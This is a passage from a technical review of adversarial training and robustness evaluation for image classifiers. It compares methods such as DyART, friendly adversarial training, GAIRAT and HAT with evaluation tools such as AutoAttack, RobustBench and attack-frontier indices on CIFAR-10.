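In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) ask what a training step does to each image's margin. They define the speed of the boundary, relative to an image, as the rate at which the margin grows while the weights change. If $\dot\theta$ is the rate of change of the weights, the speed is

$$s = -\frac{\nabla_\theta m(\delta^*, \theta) \cdot \dot\theta}{\|\nabla_\delta m(\delta^*, \theta)\|_q}$$

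The numerator is how fast training changes the logit margin loss at the nearest boundary point, and dividing by the denominator converts this into a change in distance. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the image.

For L2, this is the margin gradient of Ding and colleagues multiplied by the weight update. Xu and colleagues also prove the formula for L-infinity, where the earlier proof did not apply because the norm has kinks. In the linear example with weights (3, 4) and a score of 10, raising the bias by 0.1 widens the L-infinity margin from 1.429 to 1.443, which matches the formula's prediction of 0.1/7 = 0.014. The formula also holds at a boundary point that is only locally nearest, which is the most that practical attacks are guaranteed to find.

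They used it to examine PGD training on CIFAR-10. They took two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one from clean training and one from PGD training, and computed how a single PGD training update affected the images in its own batch. Among images with margins below 8/255, the update moved the boundary closer to 28.8% of them in the first network and 29.4% in the second. Ding and colleagues' analysis allows for this, because lowering the loss at a point beyond the boundary doesn't necessarily widen the margin. Averaging gradients over a batch could also cause it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

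DyART, short for Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, adds a cost on small margins to the ordinary clean loss. For an image with margin $R$, the cost is

$$h(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha R} \ \text{ if } R < r_0, \qquad h(R) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The threshold $r_0$ excludes margins that are already wide from training, much like the maximum margin in MMA. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly DyART prioritises widening small margins. As a margin $R$ widens, its loss falls at a rate of $e^{-\alpha R}$, which is highest when $R$ is near zero.

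Suppose two images have margins of 2/255 and 14/255. An update that narrows the first margin by one unit can still lower the total loss, but only if it widens the second by more than 1.15 units when α = 3, or 1.46 units when α = 8.

For DyART, Xu and colleagues adapt the FAB attack to find the nearest boundary point. FAB approximates a separate boundary for every wrong class, so each iteration needs a gradient for every class. DyART replaces the highest wrong logit with a smooth maximum, which combines these boundaries into a single "soft" one, so each iteration needs only one gradient. MMA's soft loss works similarly, but DyART's soft boundary is closer to the true boundary. With ten classes, the true class leads the highest wrong class by at most 0.44 logits on DyART's soft boundary, compared with 2.2 on MMA's.

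After 20 iterations, DyART checks that the point is close to the true boundary and that the pixel values that changed most moved in harmful directions. About 95% of the points pass, and training discards the rest. At a true L-infinity minimum, pixel values that moved less than the maximum must also have no remaining effect on the score. Almost no points meet this condition after so few iterations, so Xu and colleagues leave it out. The boundary points used in training are therefore probably somewhat farther away than the nearest ones.

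The weight update then follows the margin formula, including the division by slope that MMA omits. One update took 1,171 milliseconds on a ResNet-18, about 2.2 times as long as an update with 10-step PGD. DyART also needs a warm start, since a misclassified image has no margin to widen. Ten epochs of clean training at a learning rate of 0.1 were enough, but training sometimes failed after a warm start at 0.001.

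The margin threshold $r_0$ had a large effect in their ablations. On a Wide ResNet with α = 0, raising it from 16/255 to 20/255 increased accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 from 21.6% to 24.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.1% to 82.2%. Accuracy at 8/255 stayed at 54.8%.

DyART also reduced the conflict between images but did not remove it. In the network from clean training, among images with margins below 4/255, it cut the share with shrinking margins from 29.2% to 15.3%. This comparison did not include α = 0, so the improvement could come from favouring small margins or from training at the boundary alone.

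### Friendly adversarial training: stopping the attack early

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, keep PGD but stop it early. Their ideal training example has the lowest loss among those that the network confidently misclassifies:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta, y) \ge \rho$$

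The constraint requires the highest wrong-class logit to exceed the true-class logit by at least ρ. In practice, the method runs PGD and checks the prediction before each step. Once the prediction is wrong, the attack takes τ more steps and stops. If the prediction never becomes wrong, training uses the final PGD example as usual.

For fragile images, this method is close to minimum-norm training because the example lies just past the boundary. It is not necessarily the nearest such example, since PGD is designed to increase the loss rather than minimize the perturbation. For images with margins above ε, the method is ordinary PGD training.

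Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that full-strength PGD can push an image so far past the boundary that it lands among images of another class. Training then has to give different labels to inputs that the network represents similarly. They illustrated this with a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. In one of its last layers, the outputs for the two classes overlapped heavily on 20-step PGD examples but stayed mostly separate on early-stopped examples.

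They then varied τ. Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ grew, but robust accuracy levelled off after about two extra steps past the boundary. Early stopping also saves computation, especially at the start of training, when a few steps are enough to fool the network. The attack needs more steps as margins grow, so the examples become harder without a schedule, as they do in DDN training.

Friendly training also tolerates a larger ε. On a ResNet-18, the robust accuracy of PGD training fell sharply once ε exceeded about 0.06, or 15/255. Friendly training maintained its robust accuracy better, although the version with τ = 3 also declined beyond 0.09. Neither method did well against the Carlini–Wagner attack when ε was above 0.075.

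The claim that this costs no robustness is weaker than it first appeared. On a Wide ResNet, friendly training reached 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Some of the same researchers later reran both methods for *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), using a stronger PGD attack with 40 steps from each of five random starts:

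| Training | Clean, best version | Robust, best version | Clean, final version | Robust, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.9% | 51.3% | 86.6% | 46.1% |
| Friendly | 89.2% | 46.1% | 88.2% | 45.8% |

The "best version" is the checkpoint that 20-step PGD damaged least. At that point, PGD training was 5 points more robust than friendly training, but it then overfitted and lost that lead. Friendly training matches PGD training's robustness only when PGD training runs too long. With early stopping, friendly training has higher clean accuracy but lower robustness than PGD training.

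### GAIRAT: weighting images by how quickly PGD fools the network

The main proposal in that later paper is GAIRAT, which leaves the PGD examples unchanged and weights their losses. During a $K$-step attack, it counts the steps κ at which the network still classifies the image correctly. A low κ suggests a small margin. The weight is

$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(b + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

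where $b$ is a constant. With $K$ = 10 and $b$ = 0, the weight is 1.00 at κ = 0, 0.88 at κ = 4, 0.12 at κ = 6 and 0.00005 at κ = 10. GAIRAT then rescales the weights in each batch so that they average 1. Images that withstand the whole attack hardly count, unless nearly all the images in the batch do.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues offer two reasons for such strong weighting. First, even large networks have difficulty fitting all their adversarial examples, so training should use their limited capacity on the images that need it. Second, more images become robust as PGD training continues, until they outweigh the few that are still fragile. On this view, ignoring the robust images should also reduce overfitting.

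Step counts are a crude measure of distance. With their settings, each step changes a pixel value by 0.007 and ε is 0.031, so PGD can reach the edge of the ball in five steps. The remaining steps only move the example within the ball, so an example with a count of 8 does not necessarily have a larger margin than one with a count of 6.

GAIRAT looked like a clear success under PGD. On a Wide ResNet, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 57.8% under 20-step PGD, and from 51.3% to 55.6% under the stronger PGD attack. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. In the ablations, the tanh formula gave higher robust accuracy than a linear or sigmoid one. Lowering $b$, which moves more weight to fragile images, further raised accuracy under PGD but reduced clean accuracy, as did starting the weighting earlier in training.

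All these ablations measured robustness with PGD. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of both GAIRAT-trained and PGD-trained models to around 40%, which removes most or all of GAIRAT's advantage.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) exposed the problem by multiplying the network's logits by 10 before computing the loss in PGD. This changes the gradients that PGD follows without changing the network's predictions.

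| Training | 20-step PGD | 20-step PGD, logits × 10 | Stronger PGD | Stronger PGD, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.7% | 52.6% | 46.1% | 50.0% |
| Friendly | 46.8% | 68.6% | 45.8% | 69.3% |
| GAIRAT | 53.8% | 43.9% | 50.3% | 43.3% |

Scaling weakens the attack on the other two networks and strengthens it on GAIRAT's. Ranked by the lowest accuracy in each row, GAIRAT falls from first place to last. Hitaj and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients make attacks fail even though the network is not robust. The usual check of running PGD for more steps would have missed the masking, because 200 steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

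Scaling the logits can change which perturbation an attack chooses. In the earlier three-class example, cross-entropy was 0.97 for the failed attack and 0.92 for the successful one. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes the losses to 0.24 and 1.55, so an attack that maximises the scaled loss would choose the successful perturbation instead.

The gap was wider under AutoAttack. In tests by Xu and colleagues at 8/255, GAIRAT's accuracy was 38.2%, compared with 53.2% for PGD training. A version of GAIRAT that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained with 500,000 extra images reached 59.6%, but the method it modified had already reached 59.5% with the same images, and this version was also trained on Carlini–Wagner examples. These results show no sign of a real gain in robustness from the weighting itself.

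### HAT: limiting excessive margins

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training widens the margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and they blame this for part of the loss in clean accuracy. PGD training at 8/255 trains the network to keep the same prediction for perturbations up to that size, but does nothing to stop the boundary from moving much farther away.

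Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), sets a limit by training on deliberately mislabelled images. It takes the PGD perturbation, doubles it, and adds it to the original image:

$$x_{\text{helper}} = x + 2\,(x_{\text{PGD}} - x)$$

The helper example gets a wrong label, chosen using a second network trained only on clean images. If the PGD example lies 8/255 from the clean image, the helper lies 16/255 away in the same direction. A network that fits both must put the boundary between them.

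*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes HAT as adding this helper loss to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that combines the clean loss with a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and perturbed images. HAT therefore still pushes the boundary outwards, but the helper examples pull it back in. The caps in MMA and DDN training are gentler because they don't pull the boundary back.

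Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report notably higher clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, report the same pattern after adding helper adversarial examples to existing methods for reducing overfitting. Both results fit the idea that PGD training makes some margins wider than necessary. But higher clean accuracy alone does not prove that excessive margins caused the original drop in accuracy, since extra training examples can help in other ways.

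### Equal effort, or more effort for small margins?

These methods differ in how much emphasis they put on images near the boundary. Plain minimum-norm training treats all margins below the cap the same, because each adversarial example lies on the boundary. DyART and GAIRAT put more emphasis on images with small margins because these are the easiest to attack.

The logistic example from the discussion of training effort makes the difference concrete. It compared an input with a margin of 0.2 and one with a margin of 0.9, using PGD with ε = 0.5. If PGD takes ten steps of 0.125, it crosses the first input's boundary on the second step and never reaches the second input's boundary. The gradient weights are then:

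| Training | Margin 0.2 | Margin 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm, cap of 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Friendly, τ = 0 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| PGD | 0.77 | 0.17 | 4.6 |
| GAIRAT, before rescaling | 0.77 | 0.000008 | about 100,000 |

PGD training already gives fragile inputs more weight, and GAIRAT multiplies their relative weight by more than 20,000. DyART is far milder, and with α = 3 and $r_0$ = 16/255 it gives the smallest margin only about 1.2 times the weight of the largest. GAIRAT's failure is therefore evidence against extreme weighting of PGD examples, but not much evidence about slight weighting of boundary examples.

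In an ablation of DyART, Xu and colleagues tested that slight preference by setting α to zero, which gives every margin below $r_0$ the same priority and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. They used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The last column estimates the average margin, in units of 1/255, from the area under the robustness curve up to 16/255, using straight lines between the tested budgets.

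| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Average margin, up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.7% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 8.34 |
| DyART, α = 0 | 85.1% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 21.6% | 8.65 |
| DyART, α = 3 | 85.6% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 20.8% | 8.62 |
| DyART, α = 8 | 86.4% | 72.3% | 53.9% | 20.1% | 8.59 |

Favouring small margins improves accuracy on clean images and against small perturbations, but reduces it against large ones. It barely changes the average margin. DyART keeps its whole lead over PGD training at 8/255 when all margins are weighted equally, so the preference for small margins does not explain that lead.

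The pattern on Tiny ImageNet is similar. With $r_0$ = 32/255, raising α from 0 to 5 increased clean accuracy from 46.2% to 49.7%, but robust accuracy at 8/255 stayed at 18.0%. Results on CIFAR-10 with a different kind of normalisation layer were slightly more favourable to the preference, with robust accuracy at 8/255 of 50.0% for α = 8 and 49.7% for α = 0.

MMA also aims to widen the average margin, but it scored only 44.0% at 8/255 in the same tests. Its larger maximum margin of 32/255 probably explains little of the gap, since DyART still reached 53.5% with $r_0$ = 32/255 and α = 5. The two methods also differ in how they search for the boundary, how closely their soft boundaries follow the real one, and whether they divide by the slope, but Xu and colleagues did not test these differences separately.

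## How is robustness measured?

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value. It is least trustworthy when the test uses the same attack as training, because a network can learn to withstand one attack without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at large ε had no robustness to PGD. The same could happen with minimum-norm training. If DDN tends to miss a nearby part of the decision boundary, DDN training produces no examples there, and a test with DDN misses the same weakness.

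It is useful to test a network against the attack used to train it as well as several others. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran five minimum-norm attacks on their SuperDeepFool-trained network, and SuperDeepFool found the smallest perturbations. If the network had only learned to resist SuperDeepFool, one of the other attacks would probably have found smaller ones.

### Gradient masking

Attacks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. In gradient masking, which undid the results for GAIRAT, adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients are too small or too erratic to lead an attack to them. Very large logits are a simple cause. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels is

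$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\big(\nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f_y(x)\big)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$. Suppose the true class leads every other class by 110 logits. Each wrong class then has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, which is too small for standard single-precision arithmetic. The computer rounds it to zero, the whole gradient becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by 10 changes no predictions, but it raises those probabilities to about 0.00002, which is enough to compute a direction.

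Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested the effect of rescaling the logits of a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and others. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Hitaj and colleagues found that multiplying the logits made PGD stronger against GAIRAT, so no single scale suits every network.

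### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack, from the same paper, is now the standard test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune. Each attack runs only on the images where the previous ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

The first attack is APGD (Auto-PGD) with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size η. With $g$ as the usual PGD direction for the norm in question, one step is

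$$z = \Pi\big(x^k + \eta\, g\big), \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)$$

The last term is momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous move. The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball. In a run of 100 steps, APGD reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far in either of two cases:

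- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The last review left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss has not improved since.

The large early steps explore the ball, and the small later ones refine the best point.

The second attack is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If $f_{(1)} \ge f_{(2)} \ge f_{(3)}$ are the three highest logits, the loss is

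$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} f_j(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)}$$

The numerator of the DLR loss is the gap between logits that decides whether the prediction is right. Dividing by another gap between logits makes the loss independent of their scale. For example, when the first class is correct, the loss is −0.5 for both (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0). In the earlier three-class example, cross-entropy was higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. The DLR loss is −1 for the failed attack and 0.12 for the successful one, so an attack that maximises it would choose the successful one.

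AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which replaces the highest wrong logit with the logit of one chosen class and slightly changes the denominator. The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. On 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form found more adversarial examples than the untargeted one with five random starts. The largest difference was 12 percentage points.

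Across 43 networks trained for L-infinity, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The most successful fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy. APGD lowered this to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the untargeted DLR loss. On networks trained for L2, the choice of loss made little difference.

The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. AutoAttack's version runs against nine target classes, using only the boundary between the true class and one target at a time, so the computation it needs does not grow with the number of classes. FAB returns a distance for every image on which it succeeds, but AutoAttack only checks whether this distance is within ε.

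The fourth attack, Square, needs only the network's outputs. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image, keeps those that bring it closer to misclassification, and uses smaller squares as the search goes on. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image. Because Square uses no gradients, it can still succeed when gradient masking causes gradient-based attacks to fail.

The table shows robust accuracy under each attack for four networks. One is the PGD-trained network of Mądry et al., and the other three, by Atzmon et al., Pang et al., and Xiao et al., have masked gradients. All four use CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity budget of about 8/255.

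| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the PGD-trained network, the three gradient-based attacks give almost the same result, and Square is clearly weaker. On each of the other three networks, at least one attack fails badly. Under the cross-entropy attack, the Pang network appears to be the most robust of the four networks, although it has no robustness at all. FAB doesn't fool the Xiao network on any image, and Square is the strongest attack there. Targeted APGD was the most dependable attack in the whole study, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks.

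Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them. The gaps were smaller for L2, at 0.1 to 3.9 points on the five CIFAR-10 networks trained for that norm.

For those five networks, the full ensemble gives the same result as targeted APGD alone, to two decimal places. The other three attacks found no further adversarial examples. An L2 score from AutoAttack can therefore depend almost entirely on one attack, which makes an independent check with other methods more valuable.

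### RobustBench's rules

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, the budgets are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. They took these from earlier research, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same for any permitted perturbation. The leaderboard accepts only networks that meet three conditions:

- The gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. A network that rounds its inputs to a few levels breaks this rule.
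- The same input always gives the same output, so random components are not allowed.
- Making a prediction does not involve solving an optimisation problem.

Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without adding much robustness. Randomness is a particular problem for minimum-norm attacks because their examples lie on or very near the decision boundary, where a small random change in the network can restore the correct prediction. Croce and Hein therefore left FAB out when they tested randomised networks.

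Developers must also publish a paper about their method and share the network's weights with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers can temporarily list a network without its weights, but they mark it as unverified. The leaderboard shows each network's architecture and whether its training used extra data, because both strongly affect robustness. A network can therefore rank higher without having a better training method.

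Even within these rules, AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robustness. The software gives a warning if Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have run, since this suggests masked gradients. The Xiao network triggers this warning, and its robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues ran Square from 30 random starts instead of one.

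RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks, which testers design for one specific defence, and reports the lowest accuracy any attack has reached. This can change the order of the leaderboard. On the RobustBench page for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, MeanSparse would rank first with 75.3% under AutoAttack alone, but an adapted version of APGD lowers its accuracy to 73.1%, just below another network's 73.7%. The accuracy of a network with a component based on differential equations fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when testers used perturbations computed on the ordinary network it was built from.

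AutoAttack's estimate is usually much closer to the true value than this. For most networks on the page, no other attack has improved on it by more than about 0.1 points. For a few networks, mathematical verification also gives a lower limit on robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 is between 32.2%, the proven lower limit, and 32.6%, the AutoAttack result. Its developers trained it to be easy to verify, though, and its clean accuracy is only 44.7%, so the gap may be wider for other networks.

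### How many test images?

A full evaluation is slow. Croce and colleagues needed 15 hours on one graphics card to test a Wide ResNet under L2 on CIFAR-10. Many experimenters therefore use 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, which introduces sampling error. If a network's robust accuracy is $p$ and the test uses $n$ randomly chosen images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

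For $p$ = 0.68 and $n$ = 1,000, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.9 points in each direction. With all 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.5 points. The randomness in AutoAttack adds far less variation. When Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation of four networks with four random seeds each, the standard deviation was below 0.02 points.

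Measured robust accuracy depends partly on which test images are used. For the DDN-trained network of Rony and colleagues, Croce and Hein report a robust accuracy of 66.4% under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5 on the full test set, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured 67.5% on 1,000 images. The difference is less than one standard error, so sampling alone could explain it.

Comparing two networks on the same images is somewhat more precise, because only the images on which they differ affect the gap. If exactly one of the two networks withstands the attack on 100 of the 1,000 images, the standard error of the gap is about 1 point, so a lead of half a point would be weak evidence that the leading network is more robust. These calculations also ignore randomness in training, and retraining a network from another random start would change its score slightly.

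### The case against one epsilon

Even a perfect measurement at ε = 0.5 describes just one point on the robustness curve. Suppose two networks have these margins on four test images:

| Network | Margins | Clean accuracy | Robust at 0.25 | Robust at 1 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0.475 |
| Q | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.45 |

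Q is far better at ε = 0.25, but P is better at ε = 1. The ranking of real networks can also change with ε. In the DyART experiments, prioritizing small margins raised accuracy at 4/255 and lowered it at 8/255.

To find out how often robustness rankings change with the perturbation size ε, Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at ten values of ε. Under L2, 17 of them moved by at least five places in the ranking as ε changed. On ImageNet, all ten networks in the study moved by at least two places under L-infinity.

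Some change in ranking is expected. At very small ε, the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy, and at very large ε, few images remain robust on any network. The developers also trained these networks for different norms. With 1,000 test images, networks with similar scores can also swap places by chance. Under L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose order reversed beyond the usual budget, so the choice of ε seems a bigger problem under L2.

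### The attack frontier

A single minimum-norm attack may overestimate the margins, so Scionis and colleagues combine many attacks by keeping, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of them found. The robustness curve for the sizes of these perturbations is the attack frontier, the lowest curve that the pool of attacks can produce.

They then measure how close a single attack comes to the frontier with the Attack Optimality Index (AOI). This is the score that AttackBench used. Let $\rho_0$ be the network's clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ the perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero. If $A_a$ is the area under the curve of attack $a$ up to $\varepsilon_{\min}$, and $A_*$ is the area under the frontier, then

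$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_a}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_*}$$

The product $\rho_0\,\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the area that would remain if an attack fooled the network on no additional images. The index is therefore 0 for such an attack and 1 for one that reaches the frontier everywhere.

Suppose two attacks on network P find these distances:

| | Distances found | Area up to 1.1 | AOI |
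|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1.1 | 0.525 | 0.86 |
| Attack B | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.93 |
| Frontier | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 | 0.475 | 1 |

The frontier reaches zero at 1.1, so the rectangle's area is 0.75 × 1.1 = 0.825. Attack A removes 0.300 of this area and the frontier removes 0.350, a ratio of about 0.86. Neither attack is best on every image, but taking the better of the two on each image gives the frontier.

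AttackBench scored attacks one at a time and gave each the same number of queries (forward or backward passes). Scionis and colleagues instead looked for the best combination of attacks within a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Their algorithm starts with no attacks. At each step, it adds or extends the attack that raises the average AOI most per extra query. They chose the combinations using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others.

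The pool includes DDN, FMN, ALMA and a new minimum-norm version of APGD, which adjusts ε during the run much as FMN does. SuperDeepFool is not in the pool. DDN was not selected for the L2 ensemble, although it ranked first in AttackBench. An ensemble favours attacks that succeed where the others fail, so a strong attack can be redundant.

The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks:

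| | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Average AOI, ensemble | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Average AOI, AutoAttack | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Ensemble equal or better over the whole curve | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Ensemble equal or better at the usual ε | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Average robust accuracy at the usual ε, relative to AutoAttack | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The ensemble was clearly stronger under L2, where 4,000 queries were enough to match or beat AutoAttack's AOI on 12 networks. Under L-infinity the two attacks were close, and AutoAttack was slightly better at its own budget.

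The comparison over whole curves may be a little unfair to AutoAttack, which measures robust accuracy at one ε at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation sizes and connected the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below a line, the line overestimates the area under the curve. The comparison at the usual ε avoids this.

The advantage under L2 also comes from the held-out networks, none of which was trained for L2. It averaged only about 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, compared with 2.9 points on ImageNet at ε = 3. The 17 networks used to choose the ensembles included four CIFAR-10 networks trained only for L2, and on these the ensemble's robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 was always within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. AutoAttack therefore seems reliable at this budget for networks trained for L2, even though it relies heavily on targeted APGD.

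### Ranking defences without choosing epsilon

To compare networks, Scionis and colleagues reverse the construction. For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in their collection achieves under the ensemble. These distances form the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary network that is as robust on every image as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a network is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier:

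$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{A(f)}{A_{\mathrm{def}}}$$

For networks P and Q, the largest distances are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1, which give an area of 0.6. The DOI is 0.475/0.6 = 0.79 for P and 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 for Q.

Ranking networks by DOI is the same as ranking them by average margin, which MMA training is designed to increase. The choice of measure could therefore affect which method looks better.

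The choice of measure clearly matters for two of the CIFAR-10 networks under L2. At ε = 0.5, robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 71.1% for a network by Wang and others, trained for L-infinity, and 58.9% for one by Maini and others, trained for three norms together. Their DOIs are 59.5% and 60.4%, so the 12-point gap disappears. The second network's 0.9-point lead in DOI may be due to chance, since there were only 1,000 test images.

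DOI removes the need to choose one ε by giving equal weight to every ε up to the largest distance in the collection. This includes sizes too large for an attacker to use unnoticed, so DOI is not the better measure for every purpose. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their application.

Their method is also limited because both frontiers depend on the attacks and networks in the study, so adding a new one can change the scores. All the attacks follow gradients, so the ensembles can overestimate the robustness of networks with masked gradients, which AutoAttack might expose with its gradient-free Square attack. Building the frontiers also requires running every attack on the reference networks in advance, and the query limits do not count these runs.

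Once the ensembles exist, they can save time. Extra queries can only lower a network's curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already entirely below an established network's curve after 12,000, the developer can reject the new network without further testing. This assumes that the established network's curve is close to final, since a stronger attack might lower it too.

The collection contains no network trained with DDN, MMA or SuperDeepFool, so it cannot yet show how these methods compare with PGD training over the whole curve. Adding some should be easy, since the code example in Croce and colleagues loads an MMA network trained for L2.

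One network in the collection comes from a method that trains on boundary points. The entry labelled C20 and attributed to Xu is DyART, since its reference is the DyART paper. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 64.8% at 8/255 on 1,000 images. This is consistent with the 63.9% that RobustBench lists for DyART on the full test set, as the difference is less than one standard error. The collection also has two networks trained with HAT, which limits excessive margins.

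### AutoAttack++

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use a minimum-norm attack to speed up the fixed-budget test. Their AutoAttack++ replaces targeted APGD, by their account the slowest part of AutoAttack, with up to ten iterations of SuperDeepFool. If the resulting perturbation is longer than ε, they shorten it to ε. The shortened perturbation rarely fools the model, because a perturbation that only just crosses the decision boundary usually stops working when shortened.

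On six robust CIFAR-10 networks under L2, AutoAttack needed 1.3 to 2.9 times as many gradients as AutoAttack++. It is again unclear whether these counts include a separate gradient for every class.

The robust accuracies in the same table are harder to trust, because some rows do not match other sources:

| Row as labelled | Problem |
|---|---|
| Rice, 89.05% clean | The clean accuracy and AutoAttack score match the DDN-trained network |
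| Ding (MMA), 88.02% clean | The AutoAttack score is 67.6%, but Croce and Hein measured 66.1% |
| Gowal, 89.4% clean | The clean accuracy matches a network trained for L-infinity on RobustBench |

In the row that appears to be the DDN-trained network, robust accuracy is 66.4% under AutoAttack and 62.5% under AutoAttack++. In the MMA row, it drops from 67.6% to 63.4%. If these figures were right, AutoAttack would overestimate the robust accuracy of both minimum-norm-trained networks by about four points.

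That is unlikely. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that SuperDeepFool and targeted APGD succeeded on nearly the same images, differing on only a handful out of 1,000, whereas a four-point gap would be about 40 images. On the DDN-trained network, the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack agreed to within 0.3 points. On other networks trained for L2, the 12,000-query ensembles found almost nothing that AutoAttack had missed. Until someone repeats the test, AutoAttack's full-test-set scores are the better figures for these two networks.

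A safer variant runs SuperDeepFool before AutoAttack's four original attacks instead of replacing one of them. It can only match or improve on AutoAttack's result, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that it is up to twice as fast because SuperDeepFool quickly removes the images that are easy to attack.

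## Does minimum-norm training beat PGD training under L2?

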